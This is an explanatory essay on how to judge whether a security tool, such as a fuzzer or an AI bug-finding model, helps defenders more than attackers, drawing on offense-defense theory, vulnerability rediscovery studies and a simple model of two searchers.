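# How to judge whether a security technology helps defenders more than attackers

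## What it means for a tool to help defenders more

Attackers and defenders of computer systems use much of the same technology. For example, a criminal can use a program that finds mistakes in software to break in, and the software's maker can use the same program to find and fix those mistakes. Security researchers borrow a term from the study of war, the offense-defense balance, for how much attackers must invest, relative to defenders, to reach a given level of success against a given target. A security technology helps defenders more than attackers if it makes attackers invest more, relative to defenders, than they would have to without it.

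In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could search software for mistakes largely by itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model found previously unknown mistakes in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning. The model had also become much better at writing repairs. To judge which side such a tool helps more, one would have to know who else was going to find the same mistakes, how soon repairs reach the machines that need them, and what attackers would have done without the tool. Counting the mistakes it finds is not enough, because each one is useful to both sides.

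### The life of one flaw

The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. The code keeps a list of the gaps. When a new acknowledgement came in, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range made sense but did not check the start. This is usually harmless, but the numbers wrap around after 32 bits, and a start value about two billion away from the true one made the arithmetic overflow. The system then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to write to where an entry should have been, and crashed.

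A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone break its security. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. In the OpenBSD case, the exploit would be a handful of malformed packets that let someone on the other side of the world crash a machine repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate skills, and that an attack needs both. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Opus 4.6 therefore helped defenders much more than attackers.

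If an attacker had found the OpenBSD flaw in 2010, it would have been a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the software's maker either doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed. (Carlini and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any previously undiscovered flaw.) When the developers published a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, the flaw became an N-day, meaning one that is public or already fixed by the maker but still open on machines that lack the fix. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on those machines.

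A tool can act at any point in this history, and where it acts affects whom it helps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that an AI model slightly better at discovering flaws may help attackers, while one better at writing patches or detecting intruders may help defenders, and that there is no reason to expect one scale to measure both kinds of performance.

### Measuring the balance

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) traces the concept to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis separated two ideas that people conflate when they say that attack is easy: how far a dollar spent on attack goes against a dollar spent on defense, and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers kept the comparison of spending and either dropped the first-mover advantage or treated it as a separate subject.

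The simplest measure of relative efficacy is a cost ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones, in a 1995 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's at which the attacker wins. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* uses nearly the same definition, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. But Lynn-Jones's definition assumes a fixed exchange rate, so that if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million, while Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can change with the size of the defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. Half a wall is worth much less than half of a whole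 one, because the attacker can walk around the end of it.

Both cost ratios also treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has paid enough. That suits conquest better than it suits computer intrusions, where an attacker may get into some machines and not others. So Garfinkel and Dafoe start from something more general, a contest success function. Let A be the attacker's investment and D the defender's. The function F gives the success that the attacker can expect:

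expected success = F(A, D)

Two measures follow from it. For the ratio-for-success, fix a level of success, s, and find the smallest investment that would get the attacker there:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

For success-from-a-ratio, fix instead the ratio r of the defender's investment to the attacker's, and see how well the attacker does:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D ÷ r, D)

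In both cases a larger number means an easier attack. (The ratio is therefore upside down compared with Lynn-Jones's, whose 3:1 becomes one third.)

Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on security, and a criminal gang would have to spend $200,000 for a 50% chance of locking up its patient records. With s set at 50%, the ratio-for-success is 5. If both sides then buy a new bug-finder and the gang needs only $100,000, the ratio rises to 10, so the tool has helped the gang. The other measure holds the gang's budget at a fifth of the hospital's, and shows the gang's chance of success rising above 50%.

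Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investment to mean money, capability, or whatever the two sides give up, and the choice of unit affects how an analyst classifies a free tool. Such a tool costs neither side any money but adds to the capability of both. An analyst who counts dollars will therefore treat it as a change in the function F, while one who counts capability will treat it as a rise in both A and D. Garfinkel and Dafoe count capability in their own model of flaw discovery, where the winner depends on how many of the existing flaws the defender finds.

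None of this explains why anyone would pay for an attack. Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, considers this a serious omission. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she argues that any measurement must include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost, for a single operation between two particular opponents.

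Slayton works through the case of Stuxnet, the computer worm the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Most of the attackers' money went to intelligence, because they could not learn from a computer how engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. The worm set the Iranian program back by less than three months.

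On cost alone, the defense seems to have won by roughly ten to one. But Slayton also estimates that both sides valued the Iranian program at around $10 billion a year. At that value, a delay of just under three months could be worth as much as $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. Slayton doesn't make this calculation, calls the worm relatively ineffective, and adds that it probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium, so it would be a mistake to rely on the figure. Still, an attack can be worth making even when the cost ratio is ten to one against the attacker.

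In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that people also study the Cuban missile crisis, and not because it was typical. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that the ratio applies to other cases. Valeriano also hoped that wargames would supply the missing probabilities. Slayton had already asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in takes, and learned that nobody counted. Real intruders don't publish their failed attempts either. For most tools, then, nobody can fill in F with numbers, and Slayton describes even the Stuxnet figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made in hindsight. The formulas are useful mainly because anyone who uses them to make a claim about the balance has to say what A, D and success stand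 for.

Whether a tool appears to help defenders more can depend on how success is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which cites the results, the agents patched 54.3% of the flaws across 23 such contests and gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. Defense's apparent lead was no longer statistically significant when a defense counted only if the service stayed up, or only if no intruder got in at all. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium, but that seems too strong, because 23 contests are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side. The original comparison was also between rates of patching and break-ins, which don't measure success on the same scale.

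### Whose balance, and compared with what

The claim that a tool "favors defense" is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker, defender, target and period. Scholars of war came to a similar view about the balance between offense and defense. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) recommended that they stop looking for "the" balance, since there may be different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states.

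Defenders in computer security differ from one another at least as much as states do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies Slayton's argument to advanced AI models and predicts that well-resourced defenders may gain from them while trailing organizations and states fall further behind. Even when the same gang threatens both, a bug-finder on the market can help a bank that repairs its systems overnight and hurt a clinic that repairs them once a year.

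How much a tool helps attackers also depends on their goal. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* sorts cyber strategies into espionage, disruption and degradation. Slayton's comparison suggests these should be judged separately, because breaking into a network is often cheap, while making machinery fail in a precise way is expensive. A tool that makes break-ins cheaper therefore helps a spy a lot but may not help a saboteur much, since the saboteur's main expense is causing the failure.

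Whether a tool helps defenders more can depend on the period considered. Carlini and colleagues expect that attackers could gain from models like Mythos Preview in the short term and that defenders will gain in the long term. This forecast comes from the company that makes the model, but it is coherent, and a single verdict on the tool would leave out half of it.

A tool helps defenders if it shifts the balance toward them, even if attackers still have the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) sets aside the old debate over whether attackers have the upper hand and considers only which way AI is likely to shift the balance. Suppose that intruders who try to get into a town's water utility succeed nine times out of ten, and that after the utility installs a new monitoring system they succeed seven times out of ten. The system has helped the defender,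 even though most attacks still succeed. A tool may also have helped defenders even though break-ins rose in the year after it appeared, if they would have risen more without it.

### "An attacker needs only one flaw"

The best-known argument about the balance between attackers and defenders is that an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) presents this argument along with the usual reply, that most attacks take several steps and each step is a chance to catch the intruder. Both arguments are correct but incomplete, and they are worth quantifying.

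Suppose an organization has 100 entry points, each with an independent 1% chance of letting a particular attacker in. The attacker fails at all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and so gets in somewhere about 63% of the time. So far, this supports the saying. Now suppose the attacker must then do three more things, such as gaining administrator rights, reaching the machine with the valuable data and copying the data out, and that each has a 50% chance of going unnoticed. All three go unnoticed one time in eight, so the chance of complete success falls to about 8%.

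On these figures, a better alarm would probably help the defender more than a bug-finder. If a bug-finder halves the risk at every entry point, the attacker's overall chance drops from 8% to about 5%. If a better alarm halves the chance that each later step goes unnoticed, it drops to about 1%. But the attacker can try again. Ten campaigns at 8% each give about a 56% chance that at least one succeeds, if the defender learns nothing from the failures. Lohn thinks defenders often do learn, because a failed attempt can expose an attacker's methods and infrastructure.

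These calculations assume independence, but many programs contain the same borrowed library of code. If all 100 entry points depend on one library, they open together or not at all, and the chance that at least one opens is 1% instead of 63%. The organization is exposed less often, but when it is, all its entry points are open at once, and so are those of every other organization that uses the library. Lohn gives Log4j and Heartbleed, two notorious flaws in widely shared code, as examples. The later steps can be correlated too. A monitoring system that misses the first may well miss the other two, in which case the 8% rises back toward 32%. Sometimes there are no later steps. Heartbleed let attackers read other users' private information directly from servers they were meant to communicate with, with few further defenses in the way.

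Lohn also has a thought experiment about unequal finders. A strong defender finds and closes a million likely flaws, and a weak attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker has a way in if even one of the thousand is missing from the million. If each of the attacker's finds has a 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, the chance that at least one is missing is again about 63%. But if a better finder finds everything a worse one does, the weak attacker has no way in. So whether the saying about one flaw is true depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap, which can be measured.

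### Intentions, labels and headcounts

Three quicker ways of judging a tool are popular, and none of them works.

A maker's intentions can mislead us about whether a tool helps defenders more. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, this ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and the improvements that made the model better at patching also made it better at attacking. Tools intended for attack can also help defenders. Attackers share tools and techniques on forums and in public collections such as Metasploit, and Lohn notes that defenders study what they find there and adapt.

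Another mistake is to treat the label "dual-use" as a finding, since nearly everything in this field is dual-use. Anthropic says that the capabilities that make its own models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for fixing flaws. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI system can favor offense in one area of application and defense in another. A tool that writes patches and one that writes exploits could both be called dual-use, but it would be strange to conclude that they affect the balance in the same way.

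Counting who uses a tool today is also a poor way to judge whether it helps defenders more. Carlini and colleagues give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to see which make it fail. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defense, so an early count of users would have been misleading, at least about the long run. A deeper problem is that almost everyone has systems to defend and few people attack, so nearly any tool will have more defenders than attackers among its users. Yet one attacker can outweigh a great many defenders. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks did widespread damage with a single leaked exploit, EternalBlue.

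A census also has to decide who counts as a defender. Rohlf (2025), in *The definition of cyber "defense"*, complains that policy discussions reserve the word for people who monitor running systems and respond to incidents. Rohlf would count software developers and the security engineers who work with them too, because they keep flaws from reaching those systems. This seems plainly correct. A rule that allowed only incident responders to use a bug-finding tool would withhold it from the people best placed to use the results. Rohlf also believes that AI has much more to offer defense than offense. The wider definition makes that easier to believe but doesn't show it, because it doesn't account for what attackers gain.

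### Judging tools one at a time

Lohn's review is the most thorough attempt to judge a whole technology at once instead of tool by tool. It collects nine arguments from the literature that defense has the advantage and nine that offense does. The arguments for defense are that defenders design the terrain, can build in backups, can watch their own networks, can use as much computing power as they can afford, and have several layers of protection and greater numbers, while attacks take time, risk escalation and lack legitimacy. The arguments for offense are that attackers need only one success, choose the victim, the moment and the goal, and can easily find targets, while defenders must keep everything running, put up with more bureaucracy, and live with weaknesses that recur across many products or bring down whole chains of them.

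Lohn then considered how different degrees of AI progress would affect each argument, and found that most could favor either side. For example, defenders can run large models on their own hardware, whereas an intruder who sends a gigabyte of stolen code out for analysis risks discovery. But defenders lose this advantage when attackers look for flaws in open-source software, because attackers can do that on their own hardware too. AI could also write and test patches much faster, but users will tolerate only so many restarts, and a bad update can itself do a lot of harm. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines.

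Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, gives the reason in its summary of the review: attackers and defenders have too many different goals and too many ways of reaching them. The nine-to-nine score is no evidence of a draw, of course. It is a count of arguments that people have published, and nobody has weighed them. What the review does support is a change of question, from whole technologies to particular tools and the conditions under which each one raises the attacker's costs. Six criteria for that are worth testing:

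1. Overlap between finders: the share of the flaws one party knows that another party also finds independently. Fixing a flaw takes something away from attackers only if they had it or were going to find it.
2. Speed of repair: whether fixes reach the machines that need them before attackers have a working exploit.
3. Removal of whole classes of flaw: whether the technology makes a type of mistake impossible, so that nobody has to find the instances one by one.
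4. Strength against better attackers: whether the protection still holds when the attacker has more skill, money or computing power.
5. Access: who can obtain the tool and put it to use, and who gets it first.
6. Displacement: whether attackers who find one route closed can move to another at little extra cost.

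## When finding flaws helps the defender

Finding flaws helps defenders if there are so few that each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find. It also helps if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, because defenders are then repairing what attackers have found or soon will. In that case, the total number of flaws hardly matters. But if the two sides look in different places, repairs won't help much even if flaws are rare, as a reader pointed out in reply to the security writer Bruce Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015).

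### Rescorla's argument

The best-known argument that neither condition holds is in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper that the security engineer Eric Rescorla presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. The paper starts with a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program and can either report it or keep quiet.

If the researcher reports the flaw, the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines that haven't installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumes the worst, that this person is an attacker, who uses the flaw secretly at a cost of C_priv until someone notices. Then the public phase follows anyway. If p is the chance of rediscovery, reporting lowers the expected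 cost only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Rescorla expects C_priv to be the smaller cost because only a few attackers know the secret and, on one estimate, such secrets leak after about a month. If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, reporting is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. Even if the two costs are equal, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla has two reasons for thinking that p is far lower. One is that people find flaws in a more or less random order, since different researchers examine different parts of a program, so the chance that anyone rediscovers a particular flaw can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find. The other is that this share is small, because there are so many flaws. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so Rescorla checked whether discoveries slow down as a program ages, as they should if the supply of flaws is running out. Rescorla found no reliable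 sign of a slowdown in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Pooling all 1,391 flaws that could be dated, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about two and a half years at best.

Another argument against reporting flaws is that, even if attackers will eventually find them all, harm later is better than harm now. Using the slow decline in the pooled data and a discount rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculates that discovery by an attacker would have to do about 12% more harm than publication by a defender to justify reporting, and doubts that it does. This seems the weakest step, because 12% is a small difference, and an attacker who could use a flaw secretly for years instead of a month might easily exceed it.

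Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, which is a weaker claim than saying it does harm. He also limited his argument to new examples of known kinds of flaw, and said that automatic discovery may well be worthwhile.

### The replies

Simon (2004), writing in a mailing-list thread named after the paper, objected that the bugs one person finds are very much the ones that others are likely to find. Rescorla answered that this was an open question, and asked why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people who audit the same code will find the same ones. Perhaps there are too many errors for anyone to get through, or perhaps hardly anyone had looked. A tool that makes looking much easier would quickly exhaust the errors if hardly anyone had looked, but would find only a small fraction of them if there are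 too many to get through.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) looked for cases where people had independently found the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw, so Ozment checked, through published reports and by email, whether they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited reporter between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent reporters. In one case the second report came nine days after the first, and in another about fifteen months after.

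Ozment suggests several reasons for the overlap. People use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a program may be small. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples of it. The same happens with new targets. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. These patterns undermine the assumption that flaws are found in a random order.

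But 7.7% shows only that rediscovery isn't negligible. In Rescorla's inequality, a p of 7.7% would justify reporting a flaw only if secret attacks did about twelve times as much damage as public ones. The true p must be higher, because Ozment could see only the rediscoveries that happened while Microsoft was still working on a fix, usually a matter of months. We can't tell from the bulletins how much higher it is.

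The other reply is that the stock of undiscovered flaws can shrink as people find them. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter used OpenBSD's complete record of changes to trace 140 flaws to the versions that introduced them. They focused on the 87 that were already present in the May 1998 version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the flaws in that version by the end. But the decline was slow. It took more than two and a half years for people to find half of the reported flaws, and the downward trend became statistically significant only at the end of the sixth year. Two of Rescorla's four programs, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, were only about three years old when the data ended, so Rescorla could easily have missed a similar decline.

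Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD as a favorable case. Its developers care unusually strongly about security, so if its flaws weren't running out, those of other systems presumably weren't either. They also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or less interest in old code. Every study of this type has this problem, including Rescorla's. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software moved in proportion to the number of fixes. The rate of discovery may therefore stay steady because more people are searching, even as fewer flaws remain.

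### Sparse or dense flaws

Schneier (2014) argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that whether governments should keep flaws secret for use as weapons depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, the chief information security officer of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, wrote in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014) that removing one flaw is a real improvement when there are six but has no detectable value when there are six thousand.

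Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market. The government would offer ten times any competing bid for every flaw on sale, and publish them all. The plan also depends on different people finding the same flaws. Geer expected sellers who refused to deal with Americans to sell quickly, because someone else with automated tools would soon find the same flaws and sell them to the US government.

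Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) probably gives the best answer, which is that flaws are sparse in any one program, but the world has an enormous amount of code, and it changes fast. Enough work can make a particular browser or encryption library much safer without making much difference to software as a whole. The density of flaws also varies widely between programs. Geer (2019) cites a figure of 0.1 flaws per thousand lines from the code-testing company Veracode, about fifteen times the density of reported flaws in the OpenBSD study. Some of that gap must come from the difference between testing code and waiting for reports, but probably not all of it.

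Geer (2015) borrowed a way to estimate the stock of flaws from biologists, who count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. Suppose two teams search the same program independently, each finds 50 flaws, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found 20% of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about 20% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 250. If the teams use similar methods, however, they will find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too low. A large overlap therefore doesn't always mean that few flaws remain.

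### A model of two searchers

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw discovery shows how the size of the stock and the overlap combine. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and measure the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, because nobody can find more than exist. The defender finds min(N, D), and so misses a share (N − min(N, D)) / N of the total. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, the defender misses the same share of the attacker's finds. The expected number of zero-days, E[S], is the attacker's finds multiplied by that share:

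E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the model gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Share of the attacker's finds that the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A tool that takes both sides from finding 2 flaws to finding 5 helps the attacker, and one that takes them from 5 to 8 helps the defender. The advantage shifts when the defender has found half the flaws, even if the attacker's effort is only a fixed fraction of the defender's. The same improvement on both sides therefore favors attackers while search is sparse, meaning it finds a small part of the existing flaws, and defenders once it is dense, meaning it finds most of them. (Schneier's question used "sparse" and "dense" to describe the flaws themselves.)

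Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this rise and fall, in this and other kinds of conflict. Local defense superiority means that an attacker gains nothing at a point the defender fully covers. Software flaws meet this condition because a flaw that both sides know is no longer a zero-day. Defensive saturation means that with enough effort the defender can cover every point. Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of effort the attacker probably reaches a point the defender has neglected. Aggregative success means that an attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing otherwise. Missile defense probably lacks defensive saturation, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect more missiles on both sides to help only the attacker.

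The overlap between the flaws each side finds can matter as much as the effort. At an effort of 5, the attacker finds five flaws and is left with 2.5 if the defender knows half of them, but only 1 if the defender knows 80%. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find more similar sets of flaws than people do, which would favor the defender and could cancel the attacker's early gains.

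A new tool that doubles the number of flaws attackers find therefore helps the defender only if it also cuts the share the defender misses by more than half. In the example, at an effort of 2, the defender knows 20% of the flaws the attacker finds. Doubling both efforts to 4 would raise this share to 40% by chance alone, but the share would have to exceed 60% to leave the attacker worse off.

### Relaxing the assumptions

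The model has a fixed stock of flaws, while real programs keep acquiring new ones. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of the Firefox browser. The density of known flaws fell in both programs, but newly written code was not reliably any cleaner than before. (The latest versions may also look better than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws.)

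The model's prediction changes if a program keeps gaining new flaws. Suppose it gains 10 a year, and each year both sides independently find 20% of those present. The number of flaws present settles at 50, and the attacker finds 8 a year that the defender misses. Then a better tool lets both sides find 50%. In the first year, the attacker finds 12.5 flaws that the defender misses, because there is a large backlog to search. That number falls to about 8.8 in the second year and 6.9 in the third, and settles at 5. The tool therefore helps attackers for two years and defenders after that. This result depends on the defender searching every year and on new flaws not arriving at an ever-increasing rate. If the amount of code grows quickly enough, as Errata Security fears, the backlog may never clear.

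Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. In practice, the last few flaws are usually the hardest to find, and searchers waste time on ones they have already seen. If each unit of effort finds one of the ten flaws at random, including repeats, then ten units find about 65% of them instead of all ten. An attacker who makes the same effort as the defender still expects about 2.3 zero-days after ten units each, and about 1.1 after twenty. The expected number of zero-days still rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe found when they tried diminishing returns, but it falls much more slowly and never quite reaches zero.

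Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. If they repair only 70% of them, then even when both sides find all ten flaws, the attacker has three left, which is more than at the worst point in the table. If they repair half or less, any improvement in bug-finding that both sides share helps the attacker, however complete the search becomes.

Finally, the model counts the attacker's zero-days, but an attacker may need only one. Suppose each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws at random. The attacker expects just 0.9 zero-days, but still has a 90% chance of having one. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Against such an attacker, a dense search helps the defender little until it is almost complete, unless the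 two sides' finds overlap far more than chance would predict.

### Measurements of overlap

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined about 200 exploits that a private group of researchers had built and mostly kept secret, and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. According to the press release, as quoted by the security company Flashpoint, an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, and the chance that someone else found a given flaw was about 5.7% a year. If that rate held steady, others would find about a quarter of the flaws in a stockpile within five years.

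The study supports Rescorla on overlap but undermines the estimate that secret flaws leak within a month. An attacker with almost seven years to use a flaw can do a lot of damage before the public phase begins, although keeping it secret that long requires using it sparingly.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a much higher figure from different data. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the records of large open-source projects, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

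Katie Moussouris of the bug-bounty company HackerOne and researchers from MIT, Harvard and Facebook simulated the market for zero-days. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that the simulation put the overlap between the flaws known to attackers and those known to defenders at 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software. These figures come from a model, so they deserve less weight than the others, but a lower overlap in mature software is plausible because many people find the easy flaws in a new program, and the flaws left after years of repairs are hard to find. Moussouris concluded that defenders should pay for better search tools, because tools shrink an attacker's stockpile faster than rewards for individual bugs do, especially in mature software.

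The estimates differ mainly because they sample different flaws, so it would be a mistake to average them. The RAND exploits came from skilled people who wanted flaws that would last, so the sample probably leaves out many that were easy to find. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't see rediscoveries that people kept secret. Both effects lower their estimate. Public bug records cover popular programs that many people search with similar tools, often for a reward, and some duplicate reports may not be independent. Those effects raise the estimate, but a project stops collecting duplicates soon after it fixes a flaw, which lowers it, as in Ozment's study.

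The results from Ozment and from Herr and colleagues should also be read with caution because they compare people who report flaws only with each other. The question is whether defenders find the flaws that attackers have. The RAND data come closest to answering this, since a group that hoards exploits behaves more like an attacker, but the data cover only one group.

Overlap also depends on whether it is measured as a share of the defenders' list or the attackers' list. Suppose defenders find and repair 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers find 50, with 25 on both lists. Attackers knew only 2.5% of the flaws that defenders repaired, so Rescorla could fairly say that most of the repairs took nothing away from attackers. Yet defenders repaired half of the flaws that attackers had found. Rescorla's p corresponds to the 2.5%, while the number of zero-days depends on the 50%. A program of repairs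 can therefore be very effective even if p is low, provided that publishing the other 975 flaws doesn't do more harm than repairing those 25 does good.

### The verdict on overlap

Overlap is a sound criterion, but it can't permanently classify a bug-finding tool, because the same tool can help attackers more at first and defenders more as it improves. The measured rates, between about 6% and 20% a year, suggest that most software was still sparsely searched in the 2010s. In that range, a modest improvement available to everyone would probably have helped attackers at first, unless it also made the two sides' discoveries more alike. A much larger improvement could have helped defenders, if they repaired most of what they found.

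It can also change back, because whether a search is complete depends on the methods available. When a new method exposes flaws that nobody could find before, N rises, and both sides have new flaws to race for in a program they had nearly exhausted. OpenBSD's developers and outside researchers had examined its code for decades before an AI model found the flaw from 1998. Anyone who wants to know which side a bug-finder helps should therefore run it several times independently on the same program, and see how often it finds the same flaws and how soon it stops finding new ones.

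## Fuzzing and AI bug-finding as tests

In little more than a decade, programmers have gained two cheap, automatic ways to find flaws, and attackers can use both. Fuzzing spread in the 2010s, and language models became effective at finding bugs in 2026. If the overlap criterion is right, such a tool should help defenders where it finds most of a program's flaws, or where both sides use it the same way and find the same flaws. Fuzzing has a long enough record to judge, but the record of AI bug-finding is much shorter, and the best evidence comes from two web browsers.

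### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Most purely random inputs fail a program's first checks, so the code behind those checks never runs. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, gets around this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. A person picks a program that reads input, or writes a short piece of code, called a harness or fuzz target, that passes input to a function in a library. The person also supplies a few sample inputs.
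2. While compiling the program, AFL adds a recording step to each block of code. When the program jumps from one block to another, this step combines the two blocks' identifying numbers to select one of 65,536 counters, and adds one to it.
3. AFL takes a sample from its queue and alters it. It flips bits, adds small numbers, inserts awkward values such as zero or the largest 16-bit integer, and splices samples together.
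4. It runs the program on each altered input, often thousands of times a second.
5. If an input causes a jump that no earlier input caused, or repeats a familiar jump a markedly different number of times, AFL adds that input to the queue.
6. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the input for a person to study.

Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with four particular bytes. A blind fuzzer has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the crash on each attempt. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so AFL keeps that input and builds on it. Finding the bytes this way takes about 256 attempts each, or roughly a thousand for all four, if AFL always alters the right byte. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL an image-reading program and a file containing only the word "hello". After about six hours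 on an eight-core machine, AFL had constructed a valid but blank JPEG.

If the program in the same example compares all four bytes at once, there are no intermediate branches to guide the fuzzer, and the odds go back to one in 4.3 billion. (Later fuzzers have ways around this.) A fuzzer also needs a visible failure to detect a bug. Many memory errors don't crash a program, so people usually run fuzzers with AddressSanitizer, which halts the program when it detects an illegal memory access. But a login page that accepts the wrong password does nothing illegal with memory, so an ordinary fuzzer will miss the bug.

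### Thirty percent of the code

In 2016, two years after Heartbleed, Google began OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects on Google's machines. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects. Those fixes removed many flaws that attackers could have used.

Google reported in 2023 that fuzzing reached only about 30% of the average project's code. Somebody has to write the harnesses, and the volunteers who maintain free software have other work to do. OSS-Fuzz had tested the encryption library OpenSSL for years when, in 2024, a harness written by a language model exposed a flaw that had probably been there for two decades. Google said that no existing human-written harness could have found it.

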